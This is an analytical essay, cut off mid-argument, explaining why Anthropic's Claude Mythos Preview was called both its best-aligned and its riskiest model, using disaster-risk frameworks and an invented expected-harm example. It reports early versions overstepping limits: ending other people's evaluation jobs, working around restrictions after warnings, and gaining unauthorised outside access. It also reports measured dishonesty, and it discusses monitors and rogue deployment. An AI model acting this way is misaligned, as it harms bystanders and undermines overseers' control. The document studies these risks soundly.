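# Why better alignment and higher risk can coexist in one frontier model

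## A model called both the best aligned and the most risky

Claude Mythos Preview is a large language model, a program that learns from vast amounts of text to produce text and, with the right tools, to write software and operate computers. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, announced it on April 7, 2026. Anthropic limited outside access to a small number of partners who maintain important software, and only for defensive security work. It also used the model heavily in its own research and engineering.

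Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Mythos Preview as "the best-aligned model that we have released to date", by a significant margin and on essentially every dimension the company can measure. This seems to conflict with its statement a few lines later that the model likely poses "the greatest alignment-related risk of any model we have released". Between the two statements, the card also claims that the model has no significant coherent misaligned goals, meaning that it is not steadily working toward a goal nobody gave it.

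Calling one model both the best aligned and the most risky seems contradictory because most readers take "aligned" to mean nearly the same as "safe". Alignment research aims to reduce the harm that AI systems might cause through their own behaviour, so a developer's best alignment results would seem to imply its lowest alignment-related risk. Anthropic recognised this difficulty and asked in its next paragraph how all the claims could be true at once.

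The combination is surprising partly because of the superlatives, which compare Mythos Preview only with Anthropic's own earlier releases. A model can rank highest on both measures without being well aligned or very risky. Anthropic judged the risk at the time to be "very low, but higher than for previous models". That still leaves the question of why the model was rated both better aligned and riskier than its predecessors.

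### Cards, reports and propensities

A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model, reporting tests of its abilities, behaviour and safeguards. A risk report overlaps with it a good deal, but is a separate document in which the developer argues how much risk its models pose, and why using them is acceptable, given how people use them and what safeguards surround them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, provides for a risk report every three to six months. It also requires a separate analysis whenever the company publicly deploys a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. A similar rule applied in April, so Anthropic published *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview on the same day as the model's system card.

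*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl et al., 2026) defines alignment as a model's propensity to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms. Misalignment is the opposite propensity. Depending on the context, the relevant intentions may be those of the developer, the user or society at large. A propensity is how often a model tends to act in a given way in a given kind of situation, so it depends on the situation as much as on the model. For example, a model might tamper with a test once in a thousand hard programming tasks and never do anything comparable in conversation.

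The same authors define risk as the combination of the probability and severity of a harm. Their definition of alignment does not include severity, and this difference resolves much of the contradiction.

A misaligned action is one that goes against what the developer and user would accept. For its risk update, Anthropic counted actions that go against Claude's constitution, its document describing how the model should behave, and any other self-evidently undesirable actions. It included actions that added risk only as a side effect, but left out honest mistakes. For example, misreading a spreadsheet and reporting the wrong total is a mistake, but editing a file without permission to make the total come out right is a misaligned action, even if the model was only trying to finish the job.

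Anthropic's system card lists dangerous misunderstandings of a user's request among the ways a capable model can do harm, and such a misunderstanding closely resembles an honest mistake. The card's "alignment-related risk" therefore seems somewhat wider than the risk Anthropic then rated in the update, which concerns actions that could contribute to significantly harmful outcomes later on.

### Misalignment and misuse

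Misuse starts with a person who intends harm. In a pilot risk report on the models Anthropic had deployed by summer 2025, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) distinguished misuse from risks that begin in the model's own behaviour. Anthropic made the same distinction in its later risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, the predecessor of Mythos Preview, and excluded any threat in which intentional human harm plays a central role.

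Mythos Preview raised concerns about both misuse and alignment, which are easy to confuse. It can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, and Anthropic withheld general release largely because attackers could have misused that skill. The claim that it poses the greatest alignment-related risk is about harm the model might cause without being asked to.

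Some cases involve both misuse and misalignment. Anthropic's alignment assessment tests whether the model knowingly cooperates with misuse, since refusing a criminal is itself a behavioural tendency. Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026), in *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, worry that unauthorised users could get hold of the model and set off, on purpose or by accident, a failure that nobody can then control. The distinction is still useful because the remedies differ. Screening customers does a lot to prevent misuse but nothing to prevent a misaligned action inside the developer's own offices.

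### The seasoned guide

Anthropic explained its two statements by comparing the model to a mountaineering guide. A careful, seasoned guide might put clients in greater danger than a careless novice would, because clients hire the seasoned guide for harder climbs and the guide has the skill to take them to the most remote and dangerous parts. Anthropic wrote that these increases in scope and capability "can more than cancel out an increase in ...". The comparison describes something that may happen but doesn't have to.

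The company then gave three reasons why greater capability raises the risk.

- **Greater harm per failure.** When a more capable model acts on a misaligned drive or a bad misreading of a request, it can do more damage. Mythos Preview's strength in cybersecurity makes this worse, because a weaker model that tries to get around a restriction will often simply fail.
- **Methods that are harder to follow.** A more capable model working with complex tools often picks a route that the average user would not have thought of. Someone glancing over its work is then less likely to notice that anything is wrong.
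- **More autonomy with less supervision.** People can get useful work out of a more capable model while giving it more freedom and more powerful permissions, so they have a natural incentive to watch it less closely.

Unlike the other points, the reduced supervision is partly a result of better alignment. Anthropic found Mythos Preview more reliable and better aligned than anything before it, and "accordingly" came to use it broadly, often with more permissions and fewer human check-ins than earlier models got. The company's two statements are therefore more closely connected than the guide comparison suggests, because some of the added risk came from trusting a better-aligned model with less checking.

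Anthropic attributed the increased risk to Mythos Preview's greater capability and the new uses that capability made possible, not to a decline in alignment. On assessments that isolate a model's propensities and decisions, every version of Mythos Preview the company used appeared to pose less risk than Opus 4.6.

### Who picks the route, and who falls

The comparison serves its main purpose but is weaker on the question of who chooses the climb. Clients choose a peak and hire a guide to take them up it. Anthropic and its partners, not the model, decide which tasks to hand over, with what permissions, and how often a person checks in. "More autonomy with less supervision" therefore describes human decisions, and people could decide otherwise. To some extent they did, since Anthropic restricted access and urged its partners to keep the model out of settings where a reckless action could do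 harm that is hard to reverse.

A developer needs to know how risky a model is before it can meaningfully accept that risk. Anthropic acknowledged that when it first deployed early versions of the model internally, it was not aware of how much risk they posed. Its automated tests struggled to imitate long working sessions on networked computers, where the problems appeared.

Verma and Tkeshelashvili call the analogy faulty because, in their view, it presents AI risk as a matter of trust negotiated between an expert and a client, and the people in danger as adventurers who volunteered. They prefer the image of a commercial flight, in which the public are passengers and AI is the engine and, to some extent, the plane. They have a point about consent. When a researcher asked an early version of Mythos Preview to end one evaluation job, it also ended similar jobs belonging to other people, who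 had not asked it for anything. Those people worked at the company that built the model, and people outside the company have even less say.

Their complaint that the comparison humanises software is also fair, and it could be taken further than they take it. A guide is usually on the same rope as the client and may die after misjudging a slope, so clients can reasonably take some comfort from the shared danger. Users have no comparable reason to trust a model's caution.

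Verma and Tkeshelashvili have shown that the guide story is misleading about responsibility, but neither objection undermines its logic. The same logic applies to aircraft. A better-built plane can carry more risk than an older one if the airline sends it over worse terrain with a smaller crew.

The comparison with a mountain guide flatters the model most when it comes to restraint. A careful guide declines some routes and turns back when the weather closes in, and one who reliably did so might take on harder climbs without putting anyone in greater danger. But the worrying incidents with early versions of Mythos Preview were failures of this kind of restraint. Anthropic describes the model taking reckless, excessive measures in pursuit of a difficult task, occasionally after an explicit warning not to work around the obstacle. A closer comparison would be a guide who is careful on almost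 every climb but who, very rarely, cuts through a fence marked closed when the summit is nearly out of reach.

That similarity is less reassuring, because we can learn little from a guide's average caution on many ordinary climbs about how they will act on the few desperate ones, and skilled guides face more desperate climbs. It also suggests that the guide alone should not decide whether to close a route.

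### Compatible, which is less than true

Alignment describes how a model tends to act. Risk depends on those tendencies, on what the model's actions can do, and on where it acts. If a model's power and responsibilities grow faster than its tendencies improve, the risk goes up. A more capable model gets more important work with less active supervision, and it finds new ways to cause problems. Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) reached the same conclusion in *Claude Mythos*, although he doubts that tests like Anthropic's would expose a sufficiently advanced misaligned model.

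Measured alignment can also fall as capability rises. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5, the most capable model it had trained by then. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the new model did slightly worse than Mythos Preview in tests of aligned behaviour.

All this shows that the April statements are compatible, but not that either is true. If Mythos Preview were worse aligned than its predecessor in some way the tests missed, the claim of best alignment would be false, and the risk would probably be greater than Anthropic thought. If restricted access and better monitoring had more than made up for the added capability, the claim of greatest risk would be false. The guide story is consistent with all of these possibilities because it contains no measurement of the model.

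The claim of best alignment has drawn the sharper criticism. In an exchange reproduced in Mowshowitz's post, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longstanding critic of AI development, likened Mythos Preview to a brilliant candidate for imperial China's civil service examinations, who will write superb essays on Confucian ethics because predicting what the examiner wants is a matter of ability. On this view, Anthropic could perhaps claim only new high scores on its own alignment benchmarks. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute objected that the company had trained away the visible warning signs and then called the result alignment. Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic and helped draft the card, conceded that people often switch between two meanings of "alignment". But Thomas thought Anthropic had been fairly open in the card that present methods would be inadequate for a superintelligent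 system, and disagreed with Soares in substance about how little anyone knows about what happens inside these models.

Yudkowsky's argument makes a high score on an alignment test weaker evidence of alignment, especially for the most capable models, which are best able to work out what a test rewards. It does not show that Mythos Preview is misaligned. Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, has taken up the narrower question of whether Anthropic's assessment would have caught a coherently misaligned model. The claim that Mythos Preview poses the greatest risk has attracted less argument, but it is no easier to check, because Anthropic offered it as a belief about what is likely and risk cannot be measured directly.

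So we need to find out what evidence supports each part of the account: how the model tends to act, how much its actions can do, and where people use it. We also need to find out what supports the overall judgement of risk that combines those parts.

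## Hazard, exposure and vulnerability, and how they apply to an AI model

Disaster researchers divide risk into hazard, exposure and vulnerability to explain why earthquakes or floods of similar force kill very different numbers of people. The division suits Mythos Preview because one part of a risk can shrink while the total risk grows. It also has agreed definitions, which helps in a debate where people use "alignment" in two senses.

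The UN General Assembly (2017) endorsed the current definitions of hazard, exposure and vulnerability on the advice of a working group of government experts. A hazard is a process, phenomenon or human activity that may cause death, injury, property damage, social and economic disruption or environmental degradation. To describe a hazard fully, an assessor gives its location, intensity or magnitude, frequency and probability. Exposure is the presence of people, housing, infrastructure and other tangible assets where the hazard may strike. Vulnerability means the physical, social, economic and environmental conditions that make those people and assets more susceptible to harm.

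Disaster risk is the loss of life, injury and damage that could occur in a given period, "determined probabilistically as a function of hazard, exposure, vulnerability and capacity". The UN General Assembly's definitions cover technological hazards as well as natural ones. Its examples include dam failures, factory explosions and chemical spills, so a harmful action by software could reasonably be added.

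### Why disasters are not purely natural

The framework grew out of an argument about whether natural disasters are really natural. After an earthquake destroyed Lisbon in 1755, Jean-Jacques Rousseau pointed out to Voltaire that people, not nature, had packed the city with thousands of tall houses. In 1976, Phil O'Keefe, Ken Westgate and Ben Wisner argued in the journal Nature that the population's growing vulnerability better explained why disasters were becoming more common. They saw no sign that the earth or the climate had changed enough to account for the increase.

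International policy took longer to change. *How we got to now*, a history by the UN's disaster-risk office (then called UNISDR), identifies the Yokohama Strategy of 1994 as the start of a significant shift. The UN's earlier work had been mainly scientific and technical, while the strategy stressed socioeconomic vulnerability and what people could do to reduce it.

UNISDR (2015) traces vulnerability to socially constructed factors. It adds that cities, environmental damage and climate change now shape many hazards too, so their natural and human sides are hard to separate. *Disasters from A to Z*, a glossary on the UN office's information site, PreventionWeb, now goes further and says that disasters "are not natural, they result from human choices". That is a good slogan but slightly too strong, because people don't choose whether an earthquake happens.

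Two earthquakes in early 2010 illustrate the argument. A magnitude 7.0 earthquake struck Haiti on January 12, and a magnitude 8.8 earthquake, which released about 500 times as much energy, struck off the coast of Chile on February 27. Haiti's government put the death toll above 300,000, while researchers' estimates range from well under 100,000 to about 160,000. About 525 people died in Chile, many of them in the tsunami that followed.

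Chile fared far better than Haiti despite having a stronger earthquake, and vulnerability explains much of the difference. Chile had learned from several very large earthquakes and had enforced strict seismic building codes for decades. Haiti had no effective code, and many people in the capital, Port-au-Prince, lived and worked in heavy concrete buildings with too little steel.

Vulnerability is only part of the explanation, though. The Haitian earthquake was shallow and began about 25 kilometres from a city of more than two million people, whereas the Chilean one began offshore and deeper down. Magnitude measures the energy released at the source, not how hard the ground shakes under a particular house. The comparison therefore mixes vulnerability with exposure and the local strength of the hazard. A comparison of two AI models has the same problem if people also use the newer one in different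 settings.

Haiti also shows why the UN definition mentions capacity. Coping capacity is the ability of people, organisations and systems to manage adverse conditions with the skills and resources they have. The earthquake wrecked ministries and the headquarters of the UN mission, destroying part of Haiti's ability to respond just when people needed it. Even a country with excellent buildings needs rescue services, because effective precautions still leave some risk, which disaster managers call residual risk.

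### Multiplying the parts

Textbooks often write the relationship as a product:

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) calls this a notional equation and explains that the multiplication sign "merely indicates interaction". Multiplication still implies, as addition would not, that the risk is zero if any one part is zero. An earthquake under an empty desert harms nobody, however strong it is, and a town of perfectly resistant buildings would lose nothing even on an active fault.

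INFORM, a country index that the European Commission's Joint Research Centre publishes for humanitarian and development organisations, turns the idea into an actual calculation:

Risk = (Hazard and exposure)^(1/3) × (Vulnerability)^(1/3) × (Lack of coping capacity)^(1/3)

Each of the three dimensions has a score from 0 to 10, and the formula takes their geometric mean. The cube roots return the result to the same scale without changing the ranking of countries. Because the scores are multiplied, a low score on one dimension reduces the total more than it would in an ordinary average. A country with scores of 8, 2 and 2 gets about 3.2, while one with three scores of 4 gets 4, although both have an ordinary average of 4. Doubling one score raises the total by about 26 percent.

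The INFORM index merges hazard with exposure because there is no risk without physical exposure, however severe the event. It also divides vulnerability differently than a reader of the UN glossary might expect. A building's physical weakness depends on the hazard (a house may withstand wind but collapse in an earthquake), so the index counts it under hazard and exposure. Poverty and poor health matter in almost any crisis, so they count as vulnerability. Specialists can therefore draw the boundaries in different places without contradicting one another, as long as they count each factor only once.

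An INFORM score is useful for comparing countries, but it isn't a forecast. A country that scores 6 won't necessarily have twice as many deaths as one that scores 3.

Insurers do need forecasts, in money, and they get them from catastrophe models. This software usually has a module for each part of the risk, and the modellers check each module against its own kind of evidence:

- The hazard module contains thousands of simulated earthquakes or storms. Modellers adjust it until the simulated events match the historical and geological record in frequency and strength.
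- The exposure module lists the insured buildings with their location, construction, age, height and replacement cost. The data come from policy records and property surveys.
- The vulnerability module contains damage curves, which give the share of a building's value that its owner is likely to lose at each level of shaking or wind speed. Engineers fit the curves to insurance claims from past events, and fall back on laboratory tests and judgement where claims are scarce.

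Another module calculates how much of the damage the insurer must pay after deductibles and limits. Modellers then run past disasters through the whole model and compare the results with what insurers actually paid. They also need to check each module separately, because a module that overestimates the hazard can hide damage curves that underestimate the damage.

One common result is the average loss per year. GFDRR's *Impact and risk*, guidance from a disaster-risk facility at the World Bank, calls this the expected annual impact and computes it from a range of scenarios and their probabilities. A flood that would do $20 million of damage and has a 1 percent chance of happening each year contributes about $200,000 to that average.

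Hurricane Andrew, which struck Florida in 1992, did much to persuade insurers that they needed such models. It caused about $15 billion of insured losses and drove several insurers into insolvency. Many had based their prices on recent claims. But hurricane activity had been fairly low for decades while people built many more houses along the coast, so those claims were a poor guide to what a strong storm would now cost. An earlier AI model's clean record can likewise be a poor guide to its successor's risk if people have given the successor far more to do.

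Catastrophe models still fail, especially for rare extremes. Japan's official forecasts did not allow for an earthquake as large as the magnitude 9 one that struck off the Tohoku coast in 2011. AI developers are in a much weaker position than catastrophe modellers. They can count misaligned actions in tests, keep records of use and try to break their own safeguards, but they have no long history of serious losses to check the combined result against.

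### What AI researchers took from the framework

Researchers who applied the framework to AI mostly wanted to look beyond the hazard. In *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, Liu, Lauta and Maas (2018) argued that research on existential risks, which threaten human survival or humanity's long-term potential, concentrated on spectacular hazards and neglected slower, more complex ways that such catastrophes could happen. Debates about superintelligent AI, for example, had treated alignment as the core problem. A technical solution might then give governments a false sense of security and an excuse to avoid harder institutional changes.

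Liu and colleagues also treated risk as the product of hazard, exposure and vulnerability. They wrote that "a hazard is what kills us, and a vulnerability is how we die", with exposure connecting the two. They made an exception for hazards so large that exposure and vulnerability hardly matter, such as a physics experiment that made our region of space uninhabitable. An AI system able to overcome every defence might be another exception, in which case only work on the hazard itself would help. Permissions and safeguards still affect the risk from Mythos Preview, which Anthropic judged to be very low.

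Researchers can also use the equation to classify AI safety work by the factor it addresses. Hendrycks and Mazeika assigned alignment to hazard because it makes harmful tendencies rarer and less severe. They assigned monitoring to exposure, and they assigned robustness (the ability to withstand attacks and unusual situations) to vulnerability. Work on institutions and safety culture can affect all three.

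Their classification of monitoring as a way to reduce exposure is debatable, because the boundary between exposure and vulnerability is again a matter of convention. An alarm that leads someone to disconnect a model before it reaches a database reduces exposure. But if the model has already begun to alter the database, and the alarm lets an engineer stop it halfway, it is more natural to say that the alarm made the database less vulnerable.

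Hendrycks and Mazeika also offered a version of the equation that divides the product by the ability to cope. They noted that this ability may be zero if people lose control of a powerful AI system, which makes the risk infinite. The point about irreversible harm is important, but the equation then gives the same infinite risk for a remote danger and an imminent one. INFORM sets a maximum score for lack of coping capacity, so people can still compare risks when that capacity is very poor.

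Laws such as the European Union's AI Act define risk by probability and severity alone. Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati (2024), in *AI-Related Risk*, argue that separating hazard, exposure and vulnerability makes it easier to understand where a risk comes from and what would reduce it. Their companion chapter, *AI-related Risk and Uncertainty* (2024), shows that AI systems can be risky for different reasons. A system that controls traffic or the water supply is risky mainly because a malfunction could do serious harm. A recommender system on a huge online platform may do little harm to any one person but reaches tens of millions. A robot that looks after elderly people may be neither very dangerous nor widely used, but still call for great care because its users are vulnerable.

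Labeling all three only as "high-risk" would hide the different safeguards they need. The traffic system needs fewer or milder malfunctions, whereas the care robot may mostly need a nurse nearby.

The risk from a general-purpose model is difficult to divide into hazard, exposure and vulnerability. Zanotti and colleagues point out that nobody can list every use of such a model in advance, so it is hard to predict its malfunctions, the people they will reach or how susceptible those people will be. We may foresee an outcome but have no sound way to give it a probability. They call this severe uncertainty and contrast it with rolling a fair die, where a player knows both the possible outcomes and their probabilities. This uncertainty limits the framework, which may show which estimates are missing but cannot supply them.

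Official checklists had already been addressing similar ideas, often without using the terms hazard, exposure and vulnerability. *Towards Concrete and Connected AI Risk Assessment (C2AIRA)* (Xia, Lu and colleagues, 2023) examined 16 frameworks from governments, companies and other organisations. Most addressed all three in some way, although a tool from the state of Pennsylvania addressed only vulnerability.

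*Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) uses measurable indicators to assess a country's vulnerability to risks from advanced AI, its coping capacity and its adaptive capacity, meaning policies that prepare for risks over the longer term. For cyberattacks, dependence on digital services would indicate vulnerability, while the number of security professionals and how quickly organisations install software fixes would indicate coping capacity.

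Gandhi and colleagues admit that vulnerability and coping capacity overlap. They considered separating the two by defining vulnerability as the harm that would follow if society made no meaningful response, but decided this would be hard to measure. In a trial on Australia, they did not attempt an overall score. They had trouble finding current data, and without a standard of adequate resilience or scores for other countries, they could not tell whether Australia was doing well. Even for a wealthy country with good public statistics, and without assessing the AI models themselves, they could describe the components but not yet combine them into a score.

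### Is misalignment the hazard or the vulnerability?

How the terms apply to a single model depends on what is treated as the hazard. If the hazard is the model's misaligned actions, exposure is its deployment reach and vulnerability is weak safeguards. If the hazard is the model's capability, vulnerability is its misalignment.

| Term | Earthquake | Misaligned actions as the hazard | Capability as the hazard |
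|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Ground shaking, with a frequency and a strength | Harmful actions by the model, with a frequency and a severity | The model's power to do harm |
| Exposure | People and buildings near the fault | The people, systems and data that the model can reach | The people, systems and data that the model can reach |
| Vulnerability | Weak buildings and poor emergency plans | Weak safeguards, and fragile systems on the receiving end | The model's misalignment |

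Treating capability as the hazard has advantages. Hendrycks and Mazeika use the term "inherent hazard" for a danger that comes with the nature of a system, like the toxic materials in a chemical plant, which are dangerous even when nothing leaks. One could say the same of a model's skill at breaking into computers. Alignment would then be like the walls of the tank that holds the materials. This view also makes the April puzzle easy to state, because the tank has better walls than before but holds something more dangerous.

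The framework also works well for misuse. If a criminal asks a model to write an attack, the intent comes from the criminal, the power comes from the model's skill, and the model's readiness to comply is the vulnerability that makes the attack possible.

Liu and colleagues come close to this arrangement. Their table of vulnerabilities lists misaligned "apocalyptic" AI among those that people maintain on purpose, along with secret flaws that intelligence services leave in important software. They also list AI among the technologies that pose existential hazards. Because they were classifying threats to all of humanity, they could count a weakness in something people had built as a weakness in human society. Listing AI as both a vulnerability and a hazard matters more when the subject is one company's model.

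Calling misalignment a vulnerability puts the weakness in the wrong place. In the UN definition, vulnerability is a property of the people, assets or systems that a hazard strikes. A hospital with no backups is vulnerable to a model that deletes files, but the tendency to delete them is a property of the model, and the hospital can't change it. If the missing backups and the model's tendency both counted as vulnerability, an improvement in the developer's training methods could hide a decline in the hospital's backups, or the reverse.

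Capability is also awkward to treat as a hazard because, unlike a harmful action, it doesn't occur with any frequency. And users pay for most of a model's capability, so reducing the hazard would mean making the model less useful.

An early version of Mythos Preview ended more evaluation jobs than the researcher had asked it to, including other people's. If misaligned actions are the hazard, the hazard was this overreach. The other people's jobs were exposed because the model had enough access to end them. Their vulnerability depended on whether anything would block such a command and how easily the owners could restart their work. Each of these parts suggests a remedy. If capability were the hazard, the analysis would include the model's skill with the system and its overreach, but have no separate category for the missing barrier.

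So it is better to treat misaligned actions as the hazard. The main drawback is that the hazard then combines frequency and severity, which can move in opposite directions. Residual misalignment determines how often the model acts badly in a given kind of situation, and capability largely determines how severe the result can be. "The hazard went up" could describe a model that misbehaves more often or one that misbehaves less often but more destructively, so anyone using the term has to state both frequency and severity.

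The scheme needs rules to prevent double counting. An earthquake fault doesn't become more active when people move nearby, but a model that does twice as many tasks will, other things being equal, take about twice as many misaligned actions. The frequency of misaligned actions should therefore be measured per task, and the number of tasks counted under deployment reach. Supervision could also be counted twice. How closely people choose to watch a model is part of reach, while the chance that the checks they use stop a bad action is part of vulnerability, as is the ability to recover.

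### Where an AI model is unlike an earthquake

Blocking a model's command can change what the model does next, whereas strengthening a building does not change the next earthquake. The model may look for another route to the same result, as early versions of Mythos Preview sometimes did. This need not involve any hostile purpose. Floodwater also finds its way around a barrier, and engineers deal with it by looking for the lowest gap. A model is harder to guard against if it can work out how a monitor operates, or if it behaves differently when it thinks someone is watching.

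Disaster research has less to offer when the source of harm adapts to the defence. The UN definition of a hazard deliberately leaves out armed conflict, the most obvious example. Hendrycks and Mazeika reserve the word "threat" for a hazard with intent to exploit a vulnerability. People who assess terrorism risk are used to this problem, because attackers may choose another building if a city guards one.

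The strength of an AI safeguard depends on the model it is used against. A monitor that caught nearly everything a weaker model tried may catch much less of what its successor tries. Past test results are therefore less informative than they would be for a building, so developers have to test safeguards again with each new model, preferably by having skilled people or other models try to get past them.

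Capability affects vulnerability and exposure as well as the severity of the hazard. A more capable model can find ways past safeguards that used to work, which raises vulnerability. It is also more useful, so people give it more work and wider permissions, which raises exposure. But the same skills can also reduce vulnerability by helping defenders find and repair weak software, which makes the systems around the model harder to damage.

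Disaster researchers call climate change a risk driver, meaning an underlying cause that affects hazard, exposure and vulnerability. PreventionWeb's *Understanding disaster risk* explains that it can alter how often and how intensely hazards occur, affect vulnerability and shift patterns of exposure. An AI model's capability is a driver in this sense as well as a part of the hazard. Improved alignment can also be a driver. It reduces the frequency of misaligned actions, but it may also encourage people to supervise the model less, much as a new levee can encourage building on the land behind it.

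A new model seldom raises one term while leaving the others unchanged, but writing risk as a product makes these connections easy to miss. Hendrycks and Mazeika themselves warn that complex systems contain feedback loops and multiple causes, which a search for a single root cause will miss. We can still use the framework to sort effects if we don't assume that the terms are independent. For example, we can say how much a gain in capability added to severity and how much it added to reach. It would be a mistake to measure every term for an old model and then update only one of them for the new model.

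A third difference is that the developer influences hazard, exposure and vulnerability together. Anthropic trained Mythos Preview, decided who could use it, set many of the permissions and built many of the safeguards. It also carried out most of the measurements. By contrast, no public authority can weaken an earthquake, and the people who decide where a city grows rarely build its houses.

Zanotti and colleagues observe that nobody can stop an earthquake, but people can withdraw a dangerous technology from the market. A developer that is unsure about a model's behaviour can limit the model's reach, as Anthropic did in April, without waiting for better training methods.

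The disadvantage of one company controlling hazard, exposure and vulnerability is that a single mistake can affect all three. If the company wrongly believes a model is well aligned, it may underestimate the hazard and therefore grant the model wider permissions and relax the monitoring. Commercial pressure could also push all three in the same direction. A builder who doubts a city's official hazard map can still make a stronger house, but there may be nobody inside the company who is in a position to doubt its hazard estimate and act on that doubt.

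A chemical plant is a closer comparison than an earthquake. In Hendrycks and Mazeika's example, the risk falls if the plant uses less dangerous chemicals, stands farther from towns and gives its workers protective clothing. The operator can do all three, but industrial societies have generally not left such decisions, or their inspection, to the operator alone. An AI developer does not control everything that affects the risk from its model, since it cannot make a customer keep backups or a country train enough security staff.

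Despite these differences, the framework is still useful as a list of things to examine. But people applying it to an AI model can't be as confident as an insurer that each part will stay the same while they measure it.

### Means, motive and opportunity

METR, a research organisation that evaluates advanced AI, deals with some of these problems differently, using a scheme borrowed from criminal investigation. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) presents a pilot assessment of AI agents, models that carry out tasks with some independence, inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR asked whether such agents could start a "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents runs on its own without human knowledge or permission.

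METR sorted its evidence into means, motive and opportunity. Means are the harmful actions that agents could take, motive is whether they might attempt them, and opportunity is whether the attempts could succeed despite the safeguards. Means therefore corresponds to capability, motive to residual misalignment and opportunity mostly to vulnerability.

This scheme is useful because it separates ability from inclination, while "hazard" combines them. We need that distinction to understand how a model can be both better behaved and more dangerous. In METR's terms, Mythos Preview had greater means than its predecessor and, as far as the tests could show, less motive.

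But means, motive and opportunity mostly leave out exposure. Permissions count as opportunity because they affect whether an attempt can succeed. The number of tasks a model performs and the value of what it could damage have no obvious place. This is reasonable for judging whether a particular event could happen, as a detective does with a crime. It is less suitable for comparing how much harm to expect from two models, because a small chance of losing a test file would look the same as an equal chance of losing a hospital's records.

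"Motive" also fits some failures better than others. It suits an agent that sets out to escape supervision. METR defines the term broadly enough to cover any attempt at a harmful action, but the word still suggests a purpose. The model that ended other people's evaluation jobs could have been trying to finish its own task, with no wish to harm anyone. Readers who look only for a motive may miss such careless behaviour, which has been more typical of the known incidents with Mythos Preview.

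The two schemes work well together. Means, motive and opportunity help assess whether a specific, deliberate disaster is possible, while hazard, exposure and vulnerability also cover accidents and account for how much is at stake. Both imply that a model has no fixed level of risk. The same model would pose less risk with fewer permissions and a better monitor. METR designed its exercise to assess companies rather than individual models, and drew on information about how those companies used and monitored AI internally.

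## How expected harm can rise while failures become rarer

Expected harm is the sum of possible harms, each weighted by its probability. For one model over a fixed period, such as a year, it is

Expected harm = N × p × s × u

- N is the number of times people use the model.
- p is the rate of serious misaligned actions per use.
- s is the average harm that one such action would do if nothing stopped it.
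- u is the unmitigated fraction, the share of that potential harm that safeguards fail to prevent. If u is 0.4, safeguards prevent 60 percent of it.

Hazard combines p and s, N makes up most of the exposure, and u measures vulnerability. The match is imperfect. Wider permissions raise s, because the model can damage only what it can reach, and looser supervision raises u.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) warn in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* against multiplying every risk factor together, because some risk can remain even when one factor is zero. For example, a model without direct access to tools can still do harm through people who act on its output. But if any of the four factors used here is zero, expected harm is also zero.

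A "use" can be a conversation, a working session or a single reply, but N and p must be based on the same unit. In September 2026, Infosecurity Magazine reported a fourth case of an Anthropic model gaining unauthorised access to an outside organisation's systems. Anthropic had first searched 141,000 transcripts in which it believed the model could have reached the internet during a cybersecurity test. It later searched 481 million transcripts and found no further cases. Four cases are about 1 in 35,000 of the first total and 1 in 120 million of the second. Either rate is usable, but multiplying one by the other's total would give a result wrong by a factor of more than 3,000.

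### When a lower failure rate is not enough

To compare an old model with a new one, divide the new model's expected harm by the old one's. The result is greater than 1, meaning that expected harm has risen, exactly when

(new N × s × u) ÷ (old N × s × u) > (old p) ÷ (new p)

The right-hand side is the factor by which failures became rarer. If failures are four times rarer, expected harm still rises whenever N × s × u grows more than fourfold. Fairly modest growth is enough, since increasing each of N, s and u by 60 percent multiplies their product by 4.1.

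Hendrycks and Mazeika measure reliability in "nines". A system that works 99.99 percent of the time has four nines, and each further nine makes failure ten times rarer. So if N × s × u grows tenfold, alignment has to gain one nine to keep expected harm constant.

Anthropic came to a similar conclusion in its April risk update. It said that a much more capable model with propensities like those of Mythos Preview would probably get a higher risk assessment, so the company must accelerate its progress on mitigations. Under the formula, if N × s doubles every year, p × u has to halve every year to keep expected harm from rising. That pace is demanding but steady, so a developer needs to accelerate only if it has been falling behind or if the growth in N × s is speeding up.

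### An invented example

The numbers below are invented, and the unit of harm is arbitrary. The new model appears twice, once with wide use and once with limited use.

| | Old model | New model, wide use | New model, limited use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses (N) | 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 500,000 |
| Rate of serious misaligned actions (p) | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 400,000 | 1 in 400,000 |
| Expected number of such actions (N × p) | 10 | 7.5 | 1.25 |
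| Average harm of one (s) | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Unmitigated fraction (u) | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Expected harm | 5 | 12 | 2 |

Alignment improved fourfold in both cases, and the safeguards improved too. With wide use, expected harm still more than doubles, even though the model takes fewer serious misaligned actions in total. With limited use, expected harm falls by more than half. In both cases, the new model's expected harm would equal the old model's at 1.25 million uses, so which model ranks as riskier depends only on how much people use the new one.

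Each use of the new model is slightly safer, with expected harm falling from 5 to 4 per million uses. The fourfold gain in alignment cancels the fourfold rise in severity, so the reduction comes from the better safeguards. It could be reasonable for a customer deciding whether to hand over one task to prefer the new model, and for a regulator concerned with total harm to worry about it more.

The failure rates in the example are invented but plausible. Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Mythos Preview and found attempts to get around restrictions in less than 0.01 percent of the model's responses, and clearly dishonest behaviour in less than 0.0002 percent. The example's rates, 0.001 and 0.00025 percent, lie between those figures. But Anthropic's figures are upper limits, and they include early versions of the model and actions that did little or no damage. The example's values for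 harm are also invented, with no comparable figures to support them.

### The argument premise by premise

The example is one case of a general argument.

1. Serious misaligned actions become rarer per use but don't stop.
2. People use the new model more, or each remaining action could do more harm, or safeguards prevent a smaller share of that harm.
3. Together, these changes multiply N × s × u by more than the factor by which p shrank.
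4. Therefore expected harm rises.

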